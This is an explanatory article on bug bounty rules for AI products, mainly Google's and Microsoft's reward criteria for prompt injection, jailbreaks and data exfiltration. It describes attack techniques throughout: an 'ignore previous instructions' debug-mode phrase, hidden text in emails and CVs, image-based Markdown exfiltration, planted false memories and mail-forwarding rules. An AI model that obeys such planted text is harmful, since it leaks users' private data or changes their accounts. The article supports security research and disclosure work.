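# Bug bounty rules for AI products: when a prompt injection earns a reward

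## What bug bounties reward, and how prompt injection becomes an attack

A bug bounty, also called a vulnerability reward program, is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws that meet its published rules. Netscape pioneered the idea in 1995, according to *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023). Google has run its program since November 2010.

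Bounties for AI products are newer. Google (2023) published criteria for them in October of that year, and Microsoft, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have their own rules. All four companies have had to decide how to treat prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Anyone who can type into a chatbot can try it. Often the worst result is embarrassment for the vendor, but some injections let an attacker read the victim's email. The companies mostly refuse to pay for the injection alone and pay when a report shows that it leads to harm. Whether a report earns a reward therefore depends largely on what the company counts as harm and how far a researcher must carry an attack to prove it.

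### From report to award

Each program has a scope, which sets out the products and kinds of flaw it pays for. When Akgul and colleagues asked 159 bug hunters to rate the factors that decide where they work, scope rated higher than the expected reward. The scope of Google's general program, which covers its websites and apps, includes flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data. The program also lists findings that usually earn nothing. Someone who runs his own script on his own Blogger page gets no money, and someone whose attack works only if the victim types the attack code into Google Maps by hand and then double-clicks an error message probably gets none either. The same reasoning applies easily to a chatbot that misbehaves only for the person provoking it, though neither exclusion is about AI.

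A researcher who finds a flaw in scope reports it privately. The report explains the flaw, its potential impact and the steps to reproduce it, according to *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?*, an explainer from HackerOne, which hosts bounties for others. The main part of the report is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that lets the program reproduce the flaw. The program's staff then do a first review, called triage, in which they reproduce the flaw, decide whether it is in scope and rate its severity.

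The award depends largely on severity. Google uses a grid based on the kind of harm and the sensitivity of the affected product. Its panel reduces the amount if the attack needs significant help from the victim, or if the attacker needs prior access to something belonging to the victim. A report with a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix can earn 50% more, while a poor report reduces the award by half.

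Google's rules give conflicting guidance on how much a researcher must prove. The company judges impact by what the report shows, not what the flaw might allow. Yet it also asks researchers to report a potential problem as soon as they discover it, and promises that its panel will consider the maximum impact even if the reporter missed it. The panel will also reconsider an award if the reporter later submits an exploit chain, a sequence of weaknesses that together produce a harm none produces alone. A researcher with an incomplete attack has to guess which of these statements will apply. Completing the attack is also awkward because Google lets researchers target only their own accounts. In practice, showing harm to a victim means setting up a second account and acting as both attacker and victim.

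Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Google calls this "first in, best dressed", and it also excludes issues it already knows about from its AI rewards. That exclusion matters more for prompt injection than for other flaws, because every vendor already knows that planted text can sway its models. A report that shows only this adds little.

Of the 24 bug bounty hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 recalled disputing a program's evaluation, usually over whether the flaw counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. For severity disputes, HackerOne offers programs a template reply in which they invite the researcher to explain how the attack could escalate, so that they can evaluate "the full attack chain".

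Testing other people's systems can also carry legal risk, so many programs offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. Six of the 24 interviewees said they would not consider a program without one. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. It remained unclear how far such protections covered AI testing, and HackerOne (2026) launched a separate safe harbour for AI research that January. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne notes that adopting the safe harbour does not change a program's scope, so a company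 can authorise people to break its model's safeguards without owing a reward to those who succeed.

### Who attacks, and who suffers

In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the injection in their own session. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives a typical case, in which someone tells a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, claims the chatbot is now in debug mode and asks for its hidden rules.

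In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads for a victim, such as an email, web page or calendar invitation. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when most work assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, without touching the recruiter's system, instructs the model to approve him for interview by hiding a line in his CV that the recruiter never sees.

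A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content its safeguards should block. People use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and specialists disagree about how the two are related. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat them as successive steps of one attack, in which the injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model and the jailbreak overcomes the model's refusal to act on it. Simon Willison, the developer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, regards them as separate problems in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He complains that confusing them is harmful because developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to provide a napalm recipe see it as an embarrassment for the vendor and ignore it.

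Whether an attack earns a bounty depends more on its result than on its technique. Most jailbreaks result in a content issue, meaning a problem with what the model says, rather than a breach of someone's data, account or permissions. Google's 2023 criteria excluded jailbreaks and factual errors in a user's own session and directed reports of them to a separate channel. Microsoft also assesses content issues separately from security flaws.

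Three terms describe the security harms. Data exfiltration means moving a victim's data to a place the attacker can read. An unauthorised action is a change to an account, file or device that the victim did not approve; Google calls it a rogue action. Cross-user impact is harm to someone other than the attacker. This last test is broad, because even a false summary on a victim's screen affects another person, though no data has moved and the account is unchanged.

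### Why planted text works

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents as one sequence of text. Nothing reliably marks which parts are commands and which are material to read.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older web flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can fix this flaw with parameterised queries, which send commands and data to the database separately so that it can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, and that there may never be a complete fix.

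Developers can wrap untrusted text in tags, label it, or train the model to give it less weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. Researchers are working on stronger separation, including policy engines outside the model that decide which content may authorise an action. Until such separation works, David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges, and restricting what it can do.

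Willison points out that models do not do exactly the same thing every time, so planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A triager who has to reproduce the attack may see nothing happen.

### The four links

A typical attack needs four things to go right for the attacker:

1. Attacker text reaches the model.
2. The model obeys it.
3. The model can reach private data or a tool.
4. A route exists for the data or the action to take effect.

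Getting text to the model is often the easy part of an attack. Greshake and colleagues list several ways to do it, including web pages that a search turns up, emails sent to the victim, and text that the victim copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chatbot. They found that instructions on a page could affect the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the instructions were invisible to the reader.

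It is less certain that the model will obey the planted text, since vendors train models to refuse harmful requests. Brodt and colleagues call the injection a foothold that does not by itself guarantee exploitation, but they add that it may be enough if the text asks for something the model would do under ordinary conditions. Searching a mailbox is an ordinary task for a mail assistant, so an injection that asks for it may need no jailbreak.

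What an attacker can do with a prompt injection depends on what the developer has connected to the model. According to David C, the attacker can do at most what they could do with direct access to the same tools. If a chatbot has no private data and no tools, an attacker can do little beyond changing the text it displays.

An attacker still has to get stolen data out of the chat. One common method, which Willison calls Markdown exfiltration, uses an image. The planted text tells the model to include an image in its answer, at an address on the attacker's server, with the stolen text encoded in the address. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the data, to the attacker. A link also works if the victim clicks it. When the attack takes an action instead, a tool that changes an account without asking the user provides both the reach and the effect, and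 a request for confirmation can stop the attack there.

In his "lethal trifecta", Willison lists three of these conditions (untrusted content, private data and external communication) and more or less assumes the model will obey. For bounties, obedience should be a separate condition because the researcher has to demonstrate it. Brodt and colleagues instead divide attacks into seven stages modelled on malware, including reconnaissance, remote command and spread to other systems. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents, and report at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more of those stages in their abstract, but fifteen or more in their introduction. A theft from one mailbox can skip several stages, so the shorter list is more useful here.

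Willison has collected dozens of reports of data theft through prompt injection. He says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. The models still tended to follow planted instructions. Companies might therefore want to pay for reports that identify an open route, because these give engineers something they can fix, which a report showing only that a model follows planted instructions may not.

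### One mailbox, six stages

To compare the programs' rules, suppose an assistant can read its user's mailbox, summarise messages, keep notes from one session to the next, display links and images, and change mail settings.

| Stage | What happens | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user types a prompt that makes the assistant misbehave in the user's own session. | Nothing from anyone else |
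| B | A stranger's email alters the summary the victim sees. | Control over one answer |
| C | The email plants a lasting false memory in the assistant. | Influence over later answers |
| D | Mail contents reach the attacker after the victim clicks once. | A copy of private mail |
| E | Mail contents reach the attacker with no click. | A copy of private mail |
| F | The assistant changes the victim's account, for instance by adding a rule that forwards mail. | A change the victim did not approve |

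Stage A is direct injection, which affects only the person typing. From stage B onwards, the injection is indirect and the victim is someone other than the attacker.

B and C are the hard cases. A summary that omits a bank's warning, or reports that a colleague has approved a false invoice, could cost the victim money. Greshake and colleagues worried about this kind of manipulation because people over-rely on confident answers. However, the original messages are still in the mailbox for anyone who checks. The false memory in C is harder to get rid of, since it can remain after the victim deletes the email that planted it. If the assistant's notes count as part of the victim's account, C is an unauthorised action because the attacker has changed the account. Otherwise, it looks more like a recurring content issue.

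D and E both complete the chain and differ only in how the data gets out. D uses a link that the victim must click, while E uses an image that loads by itself. E is a zero-click attack, which means the victim only has to use the product normally, such as by asking for a summary of the morning's mail.

F is a different outcome from E, but not necessarily a worse one. Adding a forwarding rule changes a setting and also leaks mail, whereas deleting messages leaks nothing. Google's 2025 program for AI products rewards changes to a victim's account separately from data theft, SecurityWeek reported. Companies begin to pay at different stages, so the question for each program is which stage it chose and why.

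## Google: rewards set by what happens to the victim's account or data

Under its first reward criteria for AI products, from October 2023, Google accepted a prompt injection if the victim could not see it and it changed the state of their account or assets. In the mailbox example, the forwarding rule at stage F clearly meets that test, but the false memory at stage C meets it only if the assistant's notes count as the victim's assets.

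Google also accepted injections into a tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect users. An automatic content moderator would be one such tool. It is less clear whether the altered summary at stage B qualifies, because the victim makes the decision, for example by paying a false invoice after reading the summary.

Google's criteria included no example of stolen mail (stages D and E) among the prompt attacks. A researcher who had copied a mailbox would have had to rely on the general clause, which admitted any bug that met Google's ordinary standards for a security or abuse issue. The report would probably have qualified, because those standards cover the confidentiality of user data.

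Jailbreaks and false answers in the user's own session earned nothing. Extracting the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model could earn a reward, but only if they contained sensitive information. Recovering training data counted if the data was sensitive and not public. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, counted only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Google also refused reports of harmful answers that anyone could already find online.

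At that time, Google handled AI reports under its bounty for abuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Such risks often come with the feature, so Google usually keeps it and adds protections. Prompt injection fits this description well, because an assistant that summarises email has to read email from strangers.

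As of March 2025, these rules set rewards between $100 and $13,337, using a grid of impact and probability. A report rated high on both could earn the maximum, one rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned a credit in Google's hall of fame but no money. Impact depended on the harm to users and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. Making an injection invisible therefore helped it qualify and also raised its reward. The definition of probability did not mention how often the model follows the injection.

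### Why Google does not pay for jailbreaks

In its first year, the program received over 140 reports about generative AI products, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's other bounties. Google paid more than $50,000, or roughly $360 per report received.

Many researchers were finding jailbreaks, which the program did not cover, and asked Google to widen the scope. Google gave three reasons for excluding them.

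One reason was that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. This is a good reason not to pay for a chatbot that insults a user who provokes it. It is a weaker reason when the user wants a forbidden answer, because a model that explains how to build a weapon endangers people outside the conversation. The 2023 criteria partly addressed this by excluding answers that are already available elsewhere, but some answers are not. Google accepts that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". The argument does not apply to indirect injection, since the planted text takes effect in the victim's session.

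Google also finds it hard to tell one jailbreak from another. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so staff must decide whether two prompts exploit the same flaw, such as when one asks the model to play a chemist and another asks it to play a chemistry teacher. Indirect injection has the same problem, because anyone can reword a planted email. However, a report of stolen data also shows how the data left, and staff can compare routes more easily than wordings. For example, two differently worded emails that leak mail through the same image loader are probably one bug.

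Google's abuse rules reward a technique for manipulating ratings on Google Maps, but not a report that a particular business has fake ratings. The same distinction might help with jailbreaks. Google could pay for a new jailbreak technique and refuse individual prompts, although its staff would still have to decide what counts as a separate technique.

Google's remaining reason was that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and fully mitigating them may be infeasible. This barely distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect injection, since David C says much the same about prompt injection in general. If the lack of a complete fix ruled out payment, Google would have to refuse to pay for either. Software companies also pay for reports of ordinary bugs without expecting to find them all.

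A better argument for tying rewards to what happens to the victim's account or data is that paying for one such report can leave attackers with fewer options. If Google closes a route for stolen data, it blocks every injection that relies on that route, but a model trained to refuse one prompt may still follow a reworded version.

Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems, partly to learn how to rate their impact and identify duplicates. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for jailbreaks, so the practical difficulties can be overcome.

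Researchers can publish findings that Google won't pay for. Google's policy is "we buy bugs, not silence", but anyone who wants a reward must give the company time to fix the flaw before disclosing it.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

Google's staff could not always reproduce an attack, even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt. Google may also tune a model differently in two products, or change the tuning over time, so a flaw can disappear and later return. Responses also vary between attempts, so staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts.

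An attack that works once in a hundred attempts may be too unreliable for triage staff to confirm and still be worth fixing. If the attempts are independent, staff who make ten have less than a 10% chance of seeing the attack succeed. They would need 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. But an attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 people, all of whom ask their assistants to summarise it, can expect about 100 successes.

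Google said in 2024 that it would look for ways to collect the technical details it needs to reproduce these bugs without compromising users' privacy. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, cited this need for detail as a reason to exclude content issues from the bounty. They asked people to report such issues through each product's feedback function, because it records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

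That is a practical reason to use a different reporting channel, but it does not explain why reports sent that way should earn nothing. Google could presumably attach the same details to a paid report.

### The 2025 program

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports from the abuse bounty to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, acknowledging that "the scope of AI rewards wasn’t always clear".

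The program covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A conventional bug on a page that also has a chatbot would presumably belong in another program. The reporter must verify the flaw before submitting it and explain the threat in plain language.

Google sorts the flaws into eight categories. S1 and S2 earn the most, and A1 to A6 cover lesser harms. Most of the descriptions in the table below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The amounts are the highest base rewards, before any bonus, and come from McDade (2025), *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, and Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to 30000*.

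| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| S2: Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| A1: Phishing enablement | Plants lasting HTML on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a warning that a user supplied it | $5,000 |
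| A2: Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| A3: Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| A4: Access control bypass | Gets data out past a restriction on access | Less than $5,000 |
| A5: Unauthorised product usage | Turns on server-side features without authorisation | Less than $5,000 |
| A6: Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product from working for others | Less than $5,000 |

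The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier consists of the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, the less central Workspace applications and AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. Other AI integrations form the lowest tier, with some exceptions.

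Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one, SecurityWeek reported. Data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in the lowest tier. Changing a victim's account can therefore earn more than stealing data in Gmail, a flagship product, but the maximum is the same for both in AI Studio, a standard one.

These amounts resemble what Google pays for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a logged-in victim's browser and can act as the victim. An indirect injection similarly works through access the victim already has. In February 2025, Google paid $20,000 for cross-site scripting on its most sensitive sites and $15,000 on the next tier, the same as its later rewards for rogue actions in flagship and standard products.

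Under the same February 2025 rules, however, data theft through an AI product earned $15,000, less than the $31,337 or $20,000 for a logic flaw that exposed users' confidential information on those two tiers of sites. The victim loses the same information either way, but one possible justification for the difference is that some logic flaws let an attacker request another person's records directly, whereas an injection works only if the victim's assistant reads the planted text.

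#### From $20,000 to $30,000

Google's highest base reward is $20,000. Bonuses for the quality and novelty of the report, the same ones Google uses in its general program, can raise the award to $30,000. Several headlines gave $30,000 as the top reward, and Infosecurity Magazine at one point called it a base reward, but that figure includes the bonuses.

If the same increase is available for data exfiltration, an outstanding report could earn $22,500, more than an ordinary report of a rogue action. A researcher with a working data-theft attack might earn more by improving the report than by turning the attack into one that changes the victim's account. In February 2025, the general program gave its full bonus for a root-cause analysis with a proposed fix. Outsiders can often identify how the data got out and suggest how to prevent it, even though they cannot examine how Google trained its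 model.

#### The smart lock and the stolen summary

Google gave an example of each of the two harms that earn the highest rewards. In one, an indirect prompt injection makes Google Home, the company's smart-home system, unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes the assistant summarise all of a victim's email and send the summary to the attacker's account, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30k*.

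Both attacks have all four links that a typical attack needs. If the assistant asks the user to confirm the unlocking and the user refuses, the door stays locked and the researcher has no rogue action to report.

The lock example resembles an earlier attack in which researchers used a manipulated Google Calendar entry to open smart shutters and switch lights on and off. heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* cites that attack as an unauthorised action under the new program. Neither example involves stolen data. Google's category covers physical effects as well as changes to an online account.

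#### Where the mailbox stages fall

In the mailbox example, the misbehaviour at stage A earns nothing. The altered summary at stage B probably earns nothing either, because a single false answer doesn't change the account or persist. The false memory at stage C fits context manipulation, which is worth up to $5,000. If the panel accepts that the false memory changes the victim's account with a clear security impact, it would instead be a rogue action, worth up to $20,000.

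Stages D and E both count as data exfiltration, worth up to $15,000. The panel might pay less for D, since Google's general program reduces awards when an attack needs significant interaction by the victim. The panel decides whether a single click is significant.

The forwarding rule at stage F both changes the account and leaks mail. SecurityWeek quotes Google as promising that one panel will review all rewards and pay the highest amount available across its abuse and security tables. A researcher who reports stage F should therefore receive the reward for a rogue action, up to $20,000, even if the panel considers the leaked mail the main harm.

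### Which prompt injections Google excludes

SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list rogue actions and data exfiltration among the flaws that qualify under the new program, and indirect prompt injection is an obvious way to cause either. Both articles still gave the impression that it does not pay for prompt injection at all. SecurityWeek wrote that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases in which the model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended) are outside the program's scope, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote much the same.

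Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo have since described the scope more clearly in *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026. They say the program covers sensitive data exfiltration and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection. Google revised its Android and Chrome bounties the same year (ThaiCERT, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, 2026), but the poster describes the AI program in the same terms as at its launch.

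The exclusion applies to direct injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, where the complaint is about the model's output. Typed prompts can still be part of a report that qualifies, because Google defines an AI flaw as one in which interaction with the model is integral, and a few of the paid categories do not require a victim. Someone could extract a model's parameters, or turn on a feature without authorisation, by typing prompts in their own session, and this would harm Google. The reward would be for the stolen parameters or the unauthorised feature, since getting the model to follow a prompt earns nothing by itself.

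This leaves a gap at stage B, where an indirect injection affects someone else but only produces a false answer. A researcher could try to show that the false answer persists, which would bring the report closer to context manipulation. If the answer disappears when the victim opens a new chat, the researcher has little basis for this argument.

### What Google has paid

Google has published several totals for AI rewards. They cover different periods and possibly different programs.

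The first-year figure of over $50,000 covers reports about generative AI products. In April 2025, Google held an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo, its first dedicated to AI. The event led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. By 6 October 2025, Google had paid over $430,000 in bounties for AI-related issues, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn.

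A longer version of that review included totals for the year. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* reported that researchers had earned $390,000 in the new AI program since October, and $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in all of 2025.

| Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to October 2024 | Over $50,000 | Reports about generative AI products |
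| April 2025 | Over $400,000 | The Tokyo event |
| October 2023 to 6 October 2025 | Over $430,000 | AI-related issues across Google's bounties |
| October to December 2025 | $390,000 | The new AI program |
| January to December 2025 | $890,000 | All AI vulnerabilities |

The figures are hard to reconcile. The first year and the Tokyo event alone come to more than $450,000, which exceeds the total Google gave for the whole period to October 2025. The annual figures have a similar problem. Subtracting the new program's $390,000 from the $890,000 leaves $500,000, most of which Google would have had to pay before the new program opened. But its total for the two years before the launch was only a little over $430,000.

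Differences in counting could explain this. Google describes the Tokyo money as rewards "issued" and the $430,000 as money paid out, so some awards may have appeared in one total before the other. The annual total may also include AI flaws that researchers reported to other programs, such as Google's Chrome bounty, which added categories for AI features in 2025.

SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the full $890,000 to the AI program. If that means the program that opened in October, the attribution cannot be right unless Google counted earlier AI rewards as part of it. The split that heise online reported fits the dates better. It is safest to treat the $890,000 as a total for AI flaws in one calendar year and not add the other figures to it.

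Google's AI rewards have grown quickly. In 2024, its entire abuse bounty program, which then included AI, paid just over $290,000 for more than 250 valid bugs, according to Google (2025). In 2025, Google paid about three times as much for AI flaws alone. That was still only about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid across all its programs that year, compared with over $3.7 million for Chrome and over $3.5 million for cloud products.

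Google held the Tokyo event six months before it introduced the clearer rules, so they can't explain that part of the increase. Rewards there averaged about $5,700 per report, some sixteen times the first-year average. At Google's invitation-only events in Las Vegas and Mexico City that year, which were not limited to AI, rewards averaged about $4,900 and $5,300. Inviting experienced researchers to work on chosen targets seems to produce valuable reports whatever the subject. The Mexico City event was in October and included AI among its targets, so it may also account for some of the $390,000 that the new program paid in its first three months.

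## Microsoft: severity set by harm to another user

Microsoft sets an award in two steps. Its staff first rate the flaw as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. They then look up the amount for that severity and type of flaw in the rules of the program that covers the product. For a prompt injection, the first step matters most, because a finding with no severity rating earns nothing.

### How Microsoft rates a prompt injection

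Microsoft has a separate severity classification for AI systems. It defines prompt injection as the ability to insert instructions that make a model generate unintended output, "resulting in a specific security impact", and bases the severity rating on that impact.

| What the injection lets an attacker do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction by the user | Critical |
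| Do either of these things, but only if the user clicks or otherwise takes part | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the model's output | Content-related issue, with no severity |

Microsoft ranks data theft and unauthorised actions equally, whereas Google pays more for unauthorised actions in its flagship products. Whether an attack is Critical or Important depends on the victim's involvement. In the mailbox example, stage E is Critical and stage D is Important, although the attacker gets the same mail in both. The forwarding rule at stage F is Critical if the assistant adds it without asking. If the assistant asks the victim to confirm and the victim agrees, the rating would presumably drop to Important.

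Microsoft gives clicks as an example of interaction but does not say whether asking for a summary counts. Presumably it does not, because otherwise no injection against an assistant that reads mail only on request could be rated Critical. EchoLeak, a full exploit chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved an assistant of this kind.

The false memory at stage C is harder to rate. If saving it counts as a privileged action on the victim's behalf, the flaw is Critical, since the victim clicks nothing. If it only influences later answers, it is a content issue. Microsoft's classification has no category between these two, while Google has one for this situation worth up to $5,000.

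Microsoft uses these ratings as guidelines, and its staff also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts might therefore get a lower rating than the table suggests.

Microsoft treats extracting the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives the model, as out of scope whatever the prompt contains. Google made an exception for sensitive information, so a password in those instructions could have earned a reward there. A researcher who found one in a Microsoft product's system prompt would probably need to show what the password gives access to. Microsoft rates extracting another user's input as Important if the input is confidential and Low if it is not, even if the attacker typed much the same request as for the system prompt.

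### How a false answer lost its severity rating

Microsoft used to take manipulated answers more seriously. When it introduced the classification in 2023, its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that inserting text into a prompt was not in itself a vulnerability. The text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Severity then depended on who received the response. If only the attacker saw it, the finding was out of scope. Severity was higher if other users saw the manipulated response directly, or if someone used it to make decisions affecting them.

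The altered summary at stage B could have earned a severity rating under that rule because the victim reads it, but it is a content-related issue under the later classification.

The wording of the bounty rules changed in a similar way. The 2024 rules for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, excluded prompt injections that "only affect the attacker". The current rules, in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, exclude those that "do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". Both versions exclude Stage A. The older wording did not exclude Stage B, because a false summary affects the victim. The current wording does, unless the researcher can show a security impact, meaning something the attacker took from the victim or did in their name.

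In July 2024, Andrew Paverd, a principal research manager at Microsoft, was already advising researchers to look at what an injection can do, on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024). He said researchers must report anything that harms other users, but questioned whether an assistant behaving "slightly differently" would meet the bar. The theft of private data was among the results that interested him most.

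One practical argument for the narrower test is that if every altered answer received a severity rating, any assistant that reads email from strangers would have an open vulnerability for as long as its model could be manipulated. Microsoft (2025) sees a risk of indirect injection whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input, but considers that only some manipulated outputs lead to security impacts.

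The drawback is that someone who pays a false invoice because of a summary has still lost money. Microsoft's classification also rated a similar harm Critical when an attacker caused it by poisoning, which means tampering with a model during training, and the model generated content shown directly to other users. A false answer could therefore be Critical if the attacker planted it in the training data but have no severity if the attacker planted it in an email. One justification is that a poisoned model can mislead everyone who uses it, while an email misleads only the people whose assistants read it. Microsoft removed poisoning from the Copilot award table in September 2025.

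Microsoft's current terms also exclude attacks that aim to leak all or part of the system prompt. When the company launched its AI bounty in October 2023, the terms listed revealing the internal workings and prompts of Bing, its search engine, among the things researchers might try to do, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*.

### What one chain can earn

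The standing Copilot program covers the consumer version of the assistant, which researchers must test with a personal account. It includes Copilot on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, on phones, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft lists 14 types of flaw in its award table. These four matter most for prompt injection:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
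| Code Injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper Access Control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information Disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference Manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

These amounts are for a complete report. Low-severity findings earn nothing. Inference Manipulation, the type that includes prompt injection in the AI classification, pays the same as cross-site scripting at every severity. Google also pays about as much for its AI flaws as for cross-site scripting.

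A prompt injection that steals mail fits two of these types. It counts as Inference Manipulation because the AI classification lists theft of another user's data as a possible result of prompt injection. It also fits Information Disclosure, which Microsoft has described as covering flaws that directly reveal data. If a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest.

Suppose that the program covered the mailbox assistant, and that an attacker used the same planted email to begin four different attacks.

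| How the chain ends | As Inference Manipulation | Under another type |
|---|---|---|
| The victim reads a false summary | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mail reaches the attacker after one click | $4,000 | $6,000 as Information Disclosure |
| Mail reaches the attacker with no click | $8,000 | $12,000 as Information Disclosure |
| The attacker's code runs on Microsoft's servers, with a Critical rating | $8,000 at most | $30,000 as Code Injection |

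The label adds $2,000 to the reward for a theft that needs a click and $4,000 for one that does not. A theft that needs no click earns $4,000 or $6,000 more than one that does, depending on the label. The reward increases most when the injection is only the way to reach a conventional flaw. For that kind of report, the proof of concept has to show that code actually ran, because models sometimes produce output that falsely suggests they ran it. Microsoft excludes such cases as hallucinations.

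A second severity scale complicates the choice of label. In February 2025, Microsoft began applying its online services classification to Copilot alongside its AI classification, according to its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*. Severity on the online services scale depends partly on the kind of data involved. If a zero-click leak of less sensitive data were Critical on the AI scale but only Important on the online services scale, it would earn more as Inference Manipulation ($8,000) than as Information Disclosure ($6,000), reversing the order. The rule that the highest award applies should protect the researcher, although Microsoft keeps sole discretion over what qualifies.

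Google would pay up to $20,000 for the forwarding rule at stage F, as a rogue action, and up to $15,000 for the theft at stage E. Microsoft might pay $8,000 for the rule as a change to the victim's settings, or $12,000 as a leak of the victim's mail, so the researcher would do better to emphasise the leak. A change that leaked nothing, such as deleting messages, would earn $8,000 unless Microsoft accepted it as a flaw in access control.

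Microsoft pays nothing extra for a second harm within the same submission, but it allows any number of submissions. If the same flaw appears in several products or endpoints and needs a separate fix in each, Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* allow up to 10 awards. A researcher who finds a way to steal mail therefore has a reason to look for the same flaw in other products or endpoints before building a more elaborate attack.

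#### An award for Moderate injections that few could earn

Microsoft has paid for Moderate findings in the Copilot program since February 2025, when it said that even these flaws could have significant implications and offered up to $5,000. The current table lists $1,000 for Moderate Inference Manipulation.

It is hard to see which prompt injection would earn the $1,000 award for a Moderate rating. The AI scale lists injection outcomes only as Critical, Important or content issues. Staff could still rate an injection Moderate by considering the attack's difficulty or by using the online services scale. Otherwise, awards go from nothing for a false answer to at least $4,000 for a complete report of a one-click theft.

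#### A smaller award than in 2023

Inference Manipulation was among the best-paid types when the program began. A high-quality report of a Critical flaw could earn the top reward of $15,000, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. In November 2024, Microsoft announced that it was "permanently doubling all Copilot bounty awards", but the current maximum of $8,000 is little more than half the original amount.

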